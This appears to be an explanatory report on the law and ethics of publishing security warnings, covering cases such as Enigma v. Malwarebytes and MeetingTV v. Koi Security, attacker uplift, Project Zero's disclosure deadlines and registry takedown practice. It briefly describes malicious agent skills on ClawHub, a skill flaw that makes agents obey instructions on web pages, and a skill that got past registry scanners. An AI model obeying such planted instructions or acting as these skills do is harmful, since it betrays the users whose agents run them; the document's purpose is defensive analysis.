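Once the immunity no longer applied, the district court had to consider the labels themselves. In 2021 it dismissed the suit again, this time because it regarded "malicious", "threat" and "PUP" as opinions that nobody could prove false. It saw no additional facts that could fix the complaint.

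Enigma appealed a second time and mostly won. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (9th Cir., 2 June 2023), two of three judges held that "malicious" and "threat" could be factual claims when a security company applies them to a competitor's software, though all three agreed that "potentially unwanted program" could not be. The majority also revived Enigma's claims under New York law for deceptive business practices and interference with its business relations. It upheld the dismissal of one claim, for interference with contracts, because customers who cancelled a subscription had not broken any contract.

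Malwarebytes then argued that its labels were part of how its product worked, not advertising. On 6 June 2024 the district court refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Tushnet, a law professor, explains in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?* that Enigma alleged most Malwarebytes users had the free version, which displayed the labels near an "Upgrade Now" button. A jury could regard that as an advertisement for the paid version. Tushnet considers this an edge case and thinks the ruling may apply only to the free version.

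Malwarebytes also argued that it had published its definitions, so reasonable users would not take a "threat" to mean malware. The court replied that Enigma had alleged cancelled orders, refund requests and hundreds of complaints from users, some of whom had understood the labels that way. Publishing the definitions was not enough to end the case at that stage.

The June 2024 ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue. By then, no court had decided whether SpyHunter deserved the labels, more than seven years after they first appeared.

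### Where the majority and the dissent disagreed

The judges disagreed about whether Malwarebytes had called Enigma's software malware. Judge Clifton, writing for the majority, thought a reasonable user would read "malicious" and "threat" as identifying malware. He cited customers who had asked Enigma why Malwarebytes called its software an infection. Judge Bumatay, dissenting, replied that Malwarebytes had used "malicious" only for Enigma's web domains. In its user guide, Malwarebytes distinguished potentially unwanted programs from malware and stated that some "threats" were not malicious. He added that Enigma had not sued over the word "malware".

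They also disagreed about whether the words have a testable meaning. Clifton took malware to mean software written to get unauthorised access to a computer for a nefarious purpose. He considered this a yes-or-no question that evidence could settle. Bumatay saw a spectrum with "no verifiable line to cross". He counted at least 20 definitions of "threat" in a government glossary. He also pointed to adware, which annoys people but often pays for free programs they want, and which they may technically have agreed to install. He argued that asking whether something is or is not malicious doesn't make the answer objective, any more than asking whether green is or is not the best colour.

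Both judges relied on *Ariix v. NutriSearch*, an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide gave products up to five stars and awarded a medal to manufacturers that met two specific conditions. That court held that the stars were opinion, because someone had to choose and weigh the criteria, while the medal implied facts that could be false. Clifton compared "malicious" to the medal, and Bumatay compared it to the stars.

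The Ninth Circuit majority thought the speaker's expertise made the words more factual. It called malware status "largely a question of objective fact", at least when the label comes from a company whose business is identifying malware. Bumatay thought Malwarebytes had told users the opposite by announcing that it used its judgement and sometimes got things wrong. But that announcement was about PUPs, so it has little bearing on the domains that Malwarebytes called malicious.

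The last disagreement was about free speech. The majority pointed out that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and that Enigma would still have to prove the labels false. Bumatay wanted courts to side with the speaker whenever it is debatable whether a statement can be proved false. He warned that security companies would otherwise face liability every time a judge disagreed with how they classified a program.

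The majority has the better argument about "malicious", because whether someone built a program to steal passwords is a question of fact, even if analysts have to infer the answer from code. Bumatay is more convincing about "threat", which security companies apply to everything from viruses to weak settings. His adware example also shows that the majority's definition is hard to apply to software that users agreed to install without understanding it.

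The *Harvard Law Review* comment warns that, in both kinds of case, companies may become too cautious about flagging real threats if borderline decisions can lead to liability. It also notes that defamation requires a false statement too, so the court's view of these words could matter outside advertising law.

ClawHub displays several kinds of verdict that a court might treat differently. SkillSpector's risk score out of 100 resembles the star rating, because someone chose what to count and how much weight to give it. The label "malicious" resembles the medal. ClawHub gave that label to the stealth browser skill pkiv/browse, although Koc and colleagues attributed no wrongdoing to its publisher. If ClawHub means only that its rules forbid the skill, it could call the skill "prohibited" without implying bad intent.

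### Which parts depend on competition

The exception to Section 230 applies only if the two firms are rivals. A company that makes a blocking tool and has no competing product can still rely on *Zango*, at least in the western states. That would probably protect the maker of a tool that stopped an agent from loading a flagged skill, even if the flag was wrong.

In practice, the false advertising claim depends on competition. Malwarebytes had a reason to persuade Enigma's customers to switch, and the district court counted the rivalry in Enigma's favour. Tushnet argues that a later Supreme Court case probably removed direct competition as a strict requirement. But the statement still has to promote something, and a registry that labels someone else's free skill as malicious is seldom advertising a product of its own.

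The majority's argument about "malicious" concerned what the word means when an expert uses it. The majority mentioned that Enigma was a competitor, but the argument does not depend on that, so a judge in a defamation case against an academic or a registry could adopt it.

A dispute much like the original could arise in agent registries. Several firms offer skills that scan other skills, and attackers have uploaded fake scanners too. If one of these firms labelled a rival's genuine scanner malicious, it could lose the immunity and face a false advertising claim. A firm that suspects a rival's scanner would be wise to publish the technical evidence and let someone without a competing product decide on the label.

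### MeetingTV v. Koi Security

Koi Security, the firm that exposed ClawHavoc, is defending a lawsuit over *DarkSpectre*, an earlier report about browser extensions. *DarkSpectre*, published on 30 December 2025, attributed three malware campaigns to one Chinese group. In one, which Koi named the Zoom Stealer, 18 extensions with 2.2 million users collected meeting links, passwords and details of participants.

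Koi ended the report with a list of indicators of compromise, which are web addresses and other traces that security teams search for or block. One entry under the Zoom Stealer heading was a domain belonging to MeetingTV, a small American company that provides video meetings and webinars. Koi also wrote that the attackers used Zoomcorder, a recording service, as a "public-facing front" and a way to make money. MeetingTV, which makes Zoomcorder, denies any connection with the group.

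MeetingTV's founder, Michael Robertson, says he learned of the report only after people could no longer reach the company's sites. According to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*, he asked several security firms why they were blocking him, and one pointed to Koi. Robertson says Koi had not contacted the company before publication.

On 12 February 2026, just over six weeks after publication, Koi corrected the report. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* reports that Koi removed one MeetingTV domain and added a note. In the note, Koi wrote that the domain had appeared in code it analysed, but that there was "no evidence that this domain is connected or related in any way" to the attackers. TechRadar's *The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance* reports that Koi also removed its references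 to Zoomcorder.

The correction suggests how the mistake could have happened. Koi traced the group from an extension to the addresses in its code, and from those addresses to other extensions. This is a normal way to investigate, but malicious code can contain an innocent company's address. The address apparently did appear in the code, but putting it on a list that others use for blocking implied that it was malicious.

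Analysts who put their names to a finding can be sued personally. MeetingTV sued Koi and four people on 18 March in federal court in Southern California, and in May it added Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Koi in April. Expert Insights' *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings* identifies the four as Koi's chief executive, chief technology officer and two researchers. The *DarkSpectre* entry in Malpedia, a malware encyclopaedia, lists those two researchers as the report's authors.

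#### The blocks that remained

The correction did not restore MeetingTV's service everywhere. Robertson told Axios there were hundreds of blocklists and he often could not find out which one a business used. Most of the security vendors he contacted either did not reply or said their corporate customers would expect the block to stay. By early June, some vendors had lowered the domain's rating from malicious to medium risk, but others had not. According to Techzine, Robertson says Palo Alto Networks itself was still blocking MeetingTV.

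Others had also reused Koi's findings. The UAE Cyber Security Council cited the report in an advisory and told organisations to block known malicious domains. CircleID's *Divulging the DNS Secrets of DarkSpectre* started from 20 of Koi's indicators and looked for related ones. It is unclear whether either included MeetingTV's domain, but both show how a list can spread to places where its author can't correct it.

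MeetingTV may have little legal recourse against the vendors that kept blocking it. Most of them do not compete with it, so *Zango* would probably protect them. Koi is the more promising target because it wrote the original claim, but it cannot remove an entry from another company's product.

#### The allegation that AI caused the error

MeetingTV alleges that the false link came from Wings, Koi's analysis platform, and that nobody checked it properly. In its report, Koi advertises Wings as using "agentic AI", along with other methods, to analyse extensions. MeetingTV also alleges that Koi published the report during its sale negotiations to promote the platform and raise the sale price, according to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*.

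The evidence for an AI error is indirect. MeetingTV's main example is the extension Twitter X Video Downloader, which Koi described as the link between the Zoom Stealer and the wider group. Axios reports that MeetingTV could not match this extension to any of the identifiers Koi listed, and press accounts of the suit say MeetingTV denies that the extension ever existed. Koi's list does contain a Firefox identifier that begins with "xtwitterdownloader", which could be this extension. If it is, the claim that a model invented the extension is wrong. But the identifier doesn't show what the extension did, and it doesn't connect MeetingTV to the attackers.

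Axios also notes that MeetingTV's court filings contain no direct evidence that AI produced the disputed findings. A person following addresses from one extension to the next could have made the same mistake. Palo Alto Networks declined to answer the outlet's questions about Koi's use of AI.

If MeetingTV has to prove negligence, it needs to show that Koi failed to take reasonable care before publishing, whether the error came from an AI or an analyst. Publishing an unchecked AI result would be good evidence of that failure, as would publishing an analyst's unchecked guess. If a careful reviewer had examined the AI's result and reasonably missed the error, publishing it might not be negligent.

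Courts have only begun to deal with false statements that AI systems produce. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that the judge found no negligence and no knowing or reckless falsehood by OpenAI. Walters's case differs from MeetingTV's because the journalist who received the false answer did not publish it, whereas Koi published its findings as its own research.

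Wolf River's suit against Google may be a closer comparison. It concerns search results that falsely reported a lawsuit against Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River claims between $110 million and $210 million in damages, according to the Daily Journal. ClawHub also publishes text that a language model wrote about identifiable publishers. It describes its labels as automated, which helps readers judge them. But that disclaimer may not be enough if the label is "malicious" and software acts on it.

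#### Koi's defence

In April Koi asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that security research is protected speech and that it had never accused MeetingTV itself of being the attacker. It also suggested other reasons for the blocks, including old online complaints about MeetingTV and a separate finding by the security firm Proofpoint that MeetingTV was malicious. Robertson told Axios that the company had quickly resolved the Proofpoint dispute.

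Palo Alto Networks made a similar argument in its own motion. CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error* (2026) quotes the company's description of the report as "safety research, not competitive mudslinging". The comparison with Enigma helps Koi. Koi does not sell video meetings, so it had no obvious reason to take MeetingTV's customers, and it published the report for free on a subject of public concern. However, MeetingTV could point out that the report ended by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Koi's product.

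Koi's claim that it did not accuse MeetingTV is weaker. Its report called Zoomcorder "legitimate", which supports Koi, but also called it a front that brought in money for the attackers. Many readers would conclude that the owner of such a service was involved. The report also listed the domain among malicious infrastructure, which suggests the same thing whether or not the report named the owner.

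The argument about other causes could matter more. MeetingTV has to connect its losses to Koi's report, and a vendor might have blocked the domain because of Proofpoint or for its own reasons. One vendor told Robertson it had relied on Koi, which is useful evidence for MeetingTV, but only for that block. Neither Axios nor CTech reports a ruling on these arguments.

Contacting MeetingTV before publication might have prevented the dispute. Doing so can give a real attacker time to destroy evidence, which is a good reason not to contact the owner of an anonymous, week-old account, but a weaker one when the domain belongs to a company with customers and a named chief executive.

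### Keeper Security v. Ars Technica

A warning that doesn't allege bad intent can also lead to a lawsuit. In December 2017 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, found a flaw in the browser extension of Keeper, a password manager that came with some copies of Windows 10. A malicious website could use the flaw to steal a saved password. Keeper fixed the flaw within about a day.

The technology news site Ars Technica reported the finding, and Keeper sued the site and its reporter, Dan Goodin, for defamation. The complaint largely disputed how the article described the danger, including which users were exposed and for how long. Keeper did not deny that it had fixed a flaw. The case ended in 2018 without a court deciding whether the article was false.

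This outcome sets no rule for other reporters, but the dispute shows that an accurate vulnerability report is most open to attack over its scope. "The password manager lets websites steal passwords" covers everyone who has the program. "Version X of the browser extension lets a website steal passwords if the user has turned the extension on" covers far fewer people and is much harder to dispute. A CVE record encourages this precision by listing affected versions, but journalists can easily lose it when they turn the record into a headline.

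Keeper sued the journalist, although the finding came from a researcher at one of the world's richest companies. A small site that repeats a security firm's findings about a skill could likewise be sued instead of the firm. In the United States, the fact that someone else made the accusation first is usually not a defence by itself, so the site should check the evidence before it adopts the firm's wording.

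### Four ways to describe the same skill

Suppose a researcher tests a note-taking skill and sees it send a copy of every note to an address that its description does not mention. The researcher could describe the finding in several ways.

"Version 1.2 of this skill sends the user's notes to this address" is a factual claim, but the researcher can prove it with the code and a record of the network traffic. It does not mention the author or anyone's motives. The main dangers are technical mistakes, such as testing an altered copy or giving the wrong version number. The researcher should keep the tested files as evidence.

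A researcher might write, "We advise against installing this skill, because its description does not mention that it sends notes to this address." The advice is an opinion, but the publisher could still show that the reason given for it is false, for example if the description discloses the transfer further down the page. The researcher should therefore save a copy of the description.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an expert who writes "This skill is malicious" is probably making a factual claim about why somebody built the skill. If the expert knows only that a note-taking skill sends users' notes to an outside server, the claim could be wrong, because the server might belong to a backup service that the publisher forgot to mention. To defend the word "malicious", the expert would need more evidence, such as code that hides the transfer from the user. A company that sells a rival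 note-taking skill would take a further risk by publishing the sentence, because the skill's publisher could sue for false advertising.

A researcher who calls the skill's author a criminal would have to defend a claim about a person, and testing the skill cannot establish who wrote the harmful line or whether they broke the law. In the postmark-mcp case, security firms agreed about the code but disagreed about whether the developer or an intruder had added it. Many American states would presume that such an accusation caused harm, and an English court would expect the researcher to prove it true. The accusation also gives users no extra help, because they need to delete the skill and protect their notes whoever wrote the code.

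## What a public warning gives to attackers

Attackers will read a public warning, however carefully it is worded. Attacker uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with a publication and what the same attacker could do without it. The comparison matters because attackers also learn about flaws by reading source code, studying software updates and buying them from each other. A blog post that explains an attack gives no uplift to a thief who already uses it, but may teach the attack to another thief.

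Uplift changes the earlier calculation of when to name a component, in which B was the harm that a correct warning prevents and H the harm that a false one does. If a correct warning also causes some harm, U, by helping attackers, its net benefit is B − U. As long as B is larger than U, the threshold becomes:

p > H ÷ (H + B − U)

In the earlier hypothetical case, H was $90,000 and B was $30,000, which gave a threshold of 75%. A U of $10,000 would raise the threshold to about 82%. If U were as large as B, publishing would do no net good even if the finding were certain.

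### Malicious components and vulnerable ones

An attacker already knows what their malicious component does, so they learn little from a public warning except that someone has noticed it. They may then return under another name, as the ClawHavoc attackers did within days. But removing the listing also alerts them, even if no one publishes a warning. Imitators are a better reason for caution, because they may learn a new trick if the warning describes the method rather than just naming the component.

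Attackers don't always react to publicity. Unit 42 found that new skills were still using one of the early campaign's servers more than three months after security firms published its address. Anyone who had blocked that address in February was still protected against those skills in May.

A published name can also stay useful long after the component is removed. In November 2026 the security firm AIR Security reported fake "improved" copies of popular coding skills that installed a password-stealing program on Windows. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker's original account was gone, but 487 public repositories still carried the malicious files. Twenty of these belonged to real developers and had received the files through a stolen login token. A fair warning would treat those developers as victims, like MemTensor.

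The people who might exploit a vulnerable component are usually outsiders who don't know about the flaw. Publishing the component's name can direct them to a target that users have not yet fixed. A malicious component occasionally creates the same problem, for example if it leaves a back door that other criminals could use.

### The argument for withholding

Leaving a detail out of a warning is justified only if attackers do not already know it, knowing it would shorten their work, and defenders can protect themselves without it. If attackers already know the detail, withholding it mainly keeps defenders ignorant. If defenders need the detail to protect themselves, withholding it leaves them exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently.

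### What attackers already know

The evidence on the first premise comes mostly from security companies, which record when they first see attackers exploit a flaw and compare that date with the date of publication. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 884 flaws for which the security firm VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE record appeared. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 such flaws in the first half of 2026, with the share down to 23.43%.

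Other measurements give very different impressions. *What 500,000 servers saw* (CrowdSec, 2026) uses attack reports from servers that run CrowdSec's software. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) analyses CISA's public catalogue of exploited flaws. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security firm Rapid7, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

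| Source | Flaws | What it measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garrity, 2025 | 884 | CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 29% on or before publication; median 120 days |
| Garrity, first half of 2026 | 495 | The same | 23% on or before publication; median 80 days |
| CrowdSec, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 332 | Publication to first attack | 36% within a day, another 27% within a week |
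| Heaton, catalogue to August 2026 | 1,656 | CVE publication to confirmation in CISA's catalogue | 13% on or before publication; median 272 days |
| Pogorelec, third quarter of 2026 | 43, all high or critical severity | Public disclosure to exploitation | Average three days; 71% within a week |
| Kutscher, 2025 | Not stated | Release of a patch to exploitation | Average of about −7 days |

These results can all be right. CISA may confirm an attack long after it happened, which lengthens Heaton's median. Rapid7 counted only serious flaws that attackers had newly exploited in a single quarter. A few flaws that spies exploited secretly for months could pull Mandiant's average down to −7 days, even if a typical attack starts later. The starting date is uncertain too. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity said that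 the CVE date is a simplification, since public advisories had already described some of the flaws.

The first premise is therefore false for roughly a quarter of the flaws that attackers exploit, because somebody is already using those flaws before users know about them. Ransomware attackers rely on such flaws especially often. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware came to light because attackers were already exploiting them.

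But the table leaves out flaws with no known exploitation, which are the great majority. Garrity counted only 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 new CVE records in the first half of 2026. Some exploitation goes unseen, but a researcher who finds a flaw in a little-known MCP server will usually have no sign that an attacker found it first.

It is harder to tell how much publication itself helps attackers. Heaton's figures allow a rough comparison of exploitation rates over time. In CISA's catalogue, 175 flaws were confirmed as exploited in the first week after publication, or 25 a day. The rate fell to about five a day for the rest of the first month and about one a day for the rest of the first year. This decline would be expected if publication helped attackers, but it could also appear if publication gave them nothing, because vendors often publish a flaw in response to an attack and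 analysts watch new flaws more closely than old ones.

How much a public warning helps attackers depends on which attackers they are, as a 2025 case involving Microsoft's SharePoint software shows. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups exploited SharePoint flaws before Microsoft released patches, and three more did so afterward. Secrecy could not have kept the flaws from the first two groups, but the other three may have learned of them from the patches or the publicity. None of these sources compares published flaws with similar ones that stayed secret, so none directly measures how much publication helps attackers.

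### How much work the detail saves

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long argued that its reports save attackers little work. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that a report usually covers one step of an attack that needs several, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw. The team makes an exception for flaws in a program's design or logic, which can take little further work to exploit.

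Many flaws in agent components fall under that exception. If a skill tells the agent to obey whatever it finds on a web page, an attacker can exploit it by writing a web page, without having to write a program. Project Zero's argument is therefore weaker for skills than for the operating systems and browsers it usually studies.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw by comparing the fixed version of a program with the old one. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes for Project Zero that language models have made this comparison so fast that attackers should be assumed to have an exploit as soon as a patch appears. She calls this assumption a "reasonable, though imperfect, model". If she is right, hiding the technical details after a fix is public gains defenders very little time.

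Published exploit code is often less useful to attackers than it seems. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake exploits written by AI had become common, and that the team most often rejected a repository because it contained no exploit code. Attackers also do not always need public code. According to VulnCheck, about a third of the 2025 ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

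The measured effect of AI on attacks is smaller than Silvanovich's account might suggest. Garrity examined 1,061 flaws discovered with AI and found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. Pogorelec quotes Christiaan Beek of Rapid7, who says that AI has caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described attackers using AI in their operations. Kutscher likewise did not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

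These figures don't refute Silvanovich, though. Garrity's comparison tests whether flaws found with AI are more dangerous than others, not whether AI helps attackers exploit a flaw they have read about. Rapid7's 8% covers only what analysts noticed, and a victim can seldom tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which fits her account. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply. AI had probably made some attacks faster by then without causing a general surge.

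### What each level of detail gives to each side

The third premise, that defenders can manage without the detail, depends on which detail the warning leaves out. For a vulnerable component, the choices are roughly as follows.

| What the warning contains | What defenders can do | What attackers gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw exists somewhere in the registry | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
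| The component's name | Stop using it or run it in a sandbox | A place to look |
| The affected versions | Check their own copy and upgrade if there is a fix | A way to recognise targets, and two versions to compare once there is a fix |
| Indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of attackers' servers | Look for past attacks and block those servers | Knowledge of which traces defenders have found |
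| A technical description | Test the fix and write rules to detect attacks | The flaw itself, without a search |
| Working exploit code | Test their own systems and detection rules | An attack that needs little skill or extra work |

Most users can protect themselves with the name, the affected versions and a sentence about what to do. The advisories for mcp-remote worked this way. If there is no fix, users can still remove the component, and a skill is easier to remove than an operating system.

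Naming a flawed component helps attackers much more when the component is small. Google Project Zero points out that announcing a flaw in "the Android media server" gives attackers nothing useful, because they would still have to search a great deal of code. But a skill may be a single page of text, which a language model can read in seconds. An attacker who knows that the page has an unfixed flaw has most of what a technical description would provide. Leaving out the technical details therefore offers little protection when a small component has no fix, and the choice is mostly between naming it and staying silent.

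Indicators of compromise mainly help people who may already be victims. The attackers know their own servers, so they learn only that defenders know about those servers too. The greater danger is that a wrong entry can block an innocent company, as MeetingTV says happened to it.

Exploit code has a much smaller audience. Google Project Zero argues that the code helps administrators decide which patches are urgent and lets experts check that a fix works. A researcher could send it to those experts privately, but the team found that sharing reports under embargo led to more leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include. This is a good argument for publishing the code eventually, but it doesn't show that the code has to come out before the fix.

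### Project Zero's deadlines and early notices

Project Zero's policy falls between secrecy and immediate publication. The team first tells the vendor everything in private. Within about a week, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), who introduced these notices as a trial in July 2025, called them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The notices reveal little. For example, an entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks", reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

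A Mac owner can do nothing with that notice. Willis wrote the policy mainly for companies that build other people's code into their products. Those companies can ask the supplier about the flaw and prepare to ship the fix. A firm that bundles someone else's MCP server with its agent can do the same.

Early notices are riskier for small projects. In a Hacker News discussion of the trial, *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), the user woodruffw objected that a stable open-source project might make fewer than ten security-relevant changes in 90 days. Once attackers know a fix is coming, they can watch for it and probably identify it immediately. Most skills and MCP servers are small projects, so the objection applies especially to them.

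The full technical report follows at the deadline. Until November 2026, the vendor had 90 days to release a fix. If it met that deadline, the details stayed private for 30 days after the fix so that users could install it. In two examples from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 became public on day 113.

On 13 November Silvanovich announced a simpler rule called "Full 90", under which the details come out 90 days after the report whether or not there is a fix. Both flaws in the example would therefore become public on day 90. The new rule gives a vendor that releases a fix within 60 days more time than the old rule did, and gives a slower vendor less. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, when every vendor will have less time than under the old rule.

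The team makes exceptions when the vendor asks for earlier publication, when others have already published the details, and occasionally for hardware. A separate Google policy sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The short deadline fits the evidence on the first premise, because secrecy protects users least when attackers already know about a flaw.

Deadlines seem to make vendors act. Google Project Zero says that by July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and published only 95 of them without a fix. In the decade before the deadline, when its researchers let vendors choose the publication date, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The comparison is the team's own, and vendors probably improved for other reasons too, but it is hard to believe the deadline had no effect.

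The team's claim that publishing an unfixed flaw has a "neutral short-term effect" on attackers is less well supported. The team gives no figures, and the claim depends on exploits being expensive to build, which Silvanovich says is changing. She also says the deadline will shrink gradually because vendors feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. That fear makes sense only if publishing such flaws helps attackers, at least in the short term.

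A repair deadline makes no sense for a malicious component, because its author will not fix it. The researcher should instead report it privately to the registry, and has reason to wait before naming the component publicly only until the registry removes the listing or fails to act promptly.

### Unit 42 and the five ClawHub skills

Unit 42 published its findings on ClawHub after the malicious skills it reported had been removed. Its researchers identified five that ClawHub had not blocked and reported them all for takedown. When they published in June 2026, they wrote that OpenClaw had banned the accounts and deleted the skills. TechRadar's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, which appeared the same week, also described the skills as removed. Neither source gives the exact date of the removal.

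JFrog's public warning about the omnicogg skill in March gave attackers no new target, because the skill was itself malicious. The harm after that came from the ClawHub registry's failure to remove the skill, and anyone who had read the warning was better off than people who relied on the registry.

Once the skills were gone, their names were almost useless to criminals. Descriptions of how the schemes worked could have helped imitators more. The lure for stock traders had been public since February, but Unit 42 called two other schemes new. It reported that money-radar answered financial questions with links that earned its publisher a commission, and that letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in a way that let its operator profit from a token launch. Unit 42 records no reply from either publisher. To recognise such schemes, users need a general account of them but not the steps for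 carrying them out.

The report also explains how omnicogg got past ClawHub's checks. Companies that make scanners need this information, but it would also help anyone planning a similar skill. A private report could have reached ClawHub and its scanning partners first. Publishing the explanation did put pressure on other companies with the same weakness, but the case for including it would be stronger if those companies had already had time to fix their scanners.

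Unit 42's list of indicators is as ambiguous as Koi's because Unit 42 withheld the publishers' names. The list contains nine skill names, but the text describes only five of them, and one of the other four is "update". The publisher's account name would have shown which "update" Unit 42 meant, without helping attackers.

### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

At the opposite extreme, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse came into dispute with Microsoft over the release of working exploit code for flaws that had no fix. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft faces security community backlash over Nightmare Eclipse* reports that the researcher published code for six Windows flaws between early April and mid-May 2026. Attackers exploited three of the six before Microsoft had patched them, according to CyberScoop's *Nightmare Eclipse incident shows the researcher-vendor fights may never fully go away*.

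Three of the six flaws were exploited, a far higher rate than the 1.4 per 100 among new CVE records. The comparison exaggerates how much disclosure helped attackers, because serious Windows flaws attract attackers no matter how they become known, and some attackers may already have known about these. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here for the second premise. The exploit code worked, it came from the person who understood the flaws best, and Windows users could not simply uninstall the vulnerable component as they could a skill.

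Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, writes that the researcher claims to have reported the flaws, with exploit code, before publishing them. Microsoft, however, says it received no details in advance. The researcher also accuses Microsoft of refusing to communicate, withholding payment and credit, and deleting the account the researcher had used to report flaws. Microsoft declined to answer CyberScoop's questions, and the outlet could not reach the researcher.

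Microsoft called Nightmare Eclipse's disclosures illegal and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and the police. After an outcry from other researchers, it clarified that it would not pursue people for publishing security research, but reserved the right to act when someone breaks the law and harms customers. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme for paying researchers, told CyberScoop that Nightmare Eclipse "broke no rule and violated no duty". Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise, called the researcher petty and stressed the harm to victims, though he thought Microsoft had made things worse. Moussouris may be right about the law, but a lawful publication can still help attackers a great deal.

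The threat did not stop the publications. The Executive Brief's *Microsoft patches Nightmare Eclipse’s disclosed 0-days after disclosure-drama fallout* reports that Microsoft fixed two of the flaws, and apparently a third, in June. By 10 June the researcher had released exploit code for another flaw, in Microsoft's antivirus program, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft feud escalates as researcher drops new Windows zero-day* (2026). Another researcher, Ammar Askar, said that after a bad experience with Microsoft he would publish every flaw he found in its code editor, VS Code. He then released code that could steal developers' GitHub tokens.

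Legal threats can help attackers by discouraging the private reports that lead to fixes. Simpson cites a US government survey in which 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action was a reason they might not work with a vendor. In the same survey, 92% had used some form of coordinated disclosure, and those who went public often did so after communication broke down.

Nightmare Eclipse could have put pressure on Microsoft without publishing the code. A notice like Project Zero's, giving the product, the date of the report and a deadline, would have shown that Microsoft knew of serious flaws and had not fixed them, while attackers would still have had to find the flaws themselves. Microsoft favours the traditional 90 days, which critics quoted by CPO Magazine consider outdated now that AI can find flaws so quickly. Faster discovery is a reason to shorten the deadline, but not to release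 an exploit on the first day.

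## How app stores and package registries remove software and what they tell users

A registry that finds malware in its own catalogue can act the same day because it doesn't have to wait for a fix. App stores and package registries have done this for years. People usually use "removal" for four acts: hiding a listing, removing it, disabling copies that people have already installed, and telling users why. An operator can do some of these without the others.

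### Whom each act protects

Hiding software makes it harder to find. Google's *Enforcement Process* describes a "limited visibility" state for apps in Google Play, the company's Android app store. Anyone with a direct link to an app in this state can still open its listing and install it. Hiding therefore protects people who browse the store, but not those who follow a link in an attacker's message.

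Removing a listing stops new downloads from that store or registry. People who installed the software earlier keep it and may not be told about the removal. Other catalogues may keep their copies. The *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, warned that mirrors (copies of the registry) may be slower to delete malware than PyPI itself. If the software was flawed but not malicious, removal can leave its users worse off, because they may not get a fixed version until the store accepts the software again.

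Disabling installed copies protects people who already have the software, including those who never read security news. Only an operator with some control over the user's device can do this. Google can switch off a Chrome extension remotely because it makes the browser, but npm and PyPI cannot recall files that users have downloaded. Disabling also can't undo a theft, and a user whose extension suddenly stops working might blame a bug and keep using the password that the extension stole.

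When an app store or package registry explains why it removed software, the explanation can give users who installed it a reason to change their passwords. It can also help people who got the software elsewhere, if it identifies the software precisely. But it only helps people who see and believe it.

### Practice at five operators

| Operator | What a visitor sees | Publisher named | Past users | Appeal |
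| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's App Store | No listing | No | Installed copies usually keep working, without a warning | To Apple's App Review Board |
| Google Play | No listing | No | Play Protect may warn them, or disable or delete a harmful app | One for each enforcement action |
| Chrome Web Store, policy violation | A "page not found" error | No | Chrome disables the extension after several weeks and says that it broke the rules | Through the developer dashboard |
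| Chrome Web Store, malware | A "page not found" error | No | Chrome disables the extension and says that it contained malware | The same, but Google does not email the publisher about the takedown |
| npm, malware | A placeholder that says npm removed malicious code | No | No direct message, but security tools can check the advisory | By contacting npm |
| PyPI, quarantine | A project that cannot be installed | Not in the status marker | No direct message, but an installer can display the status | By contacting the administrators, who can lift the quarantine |

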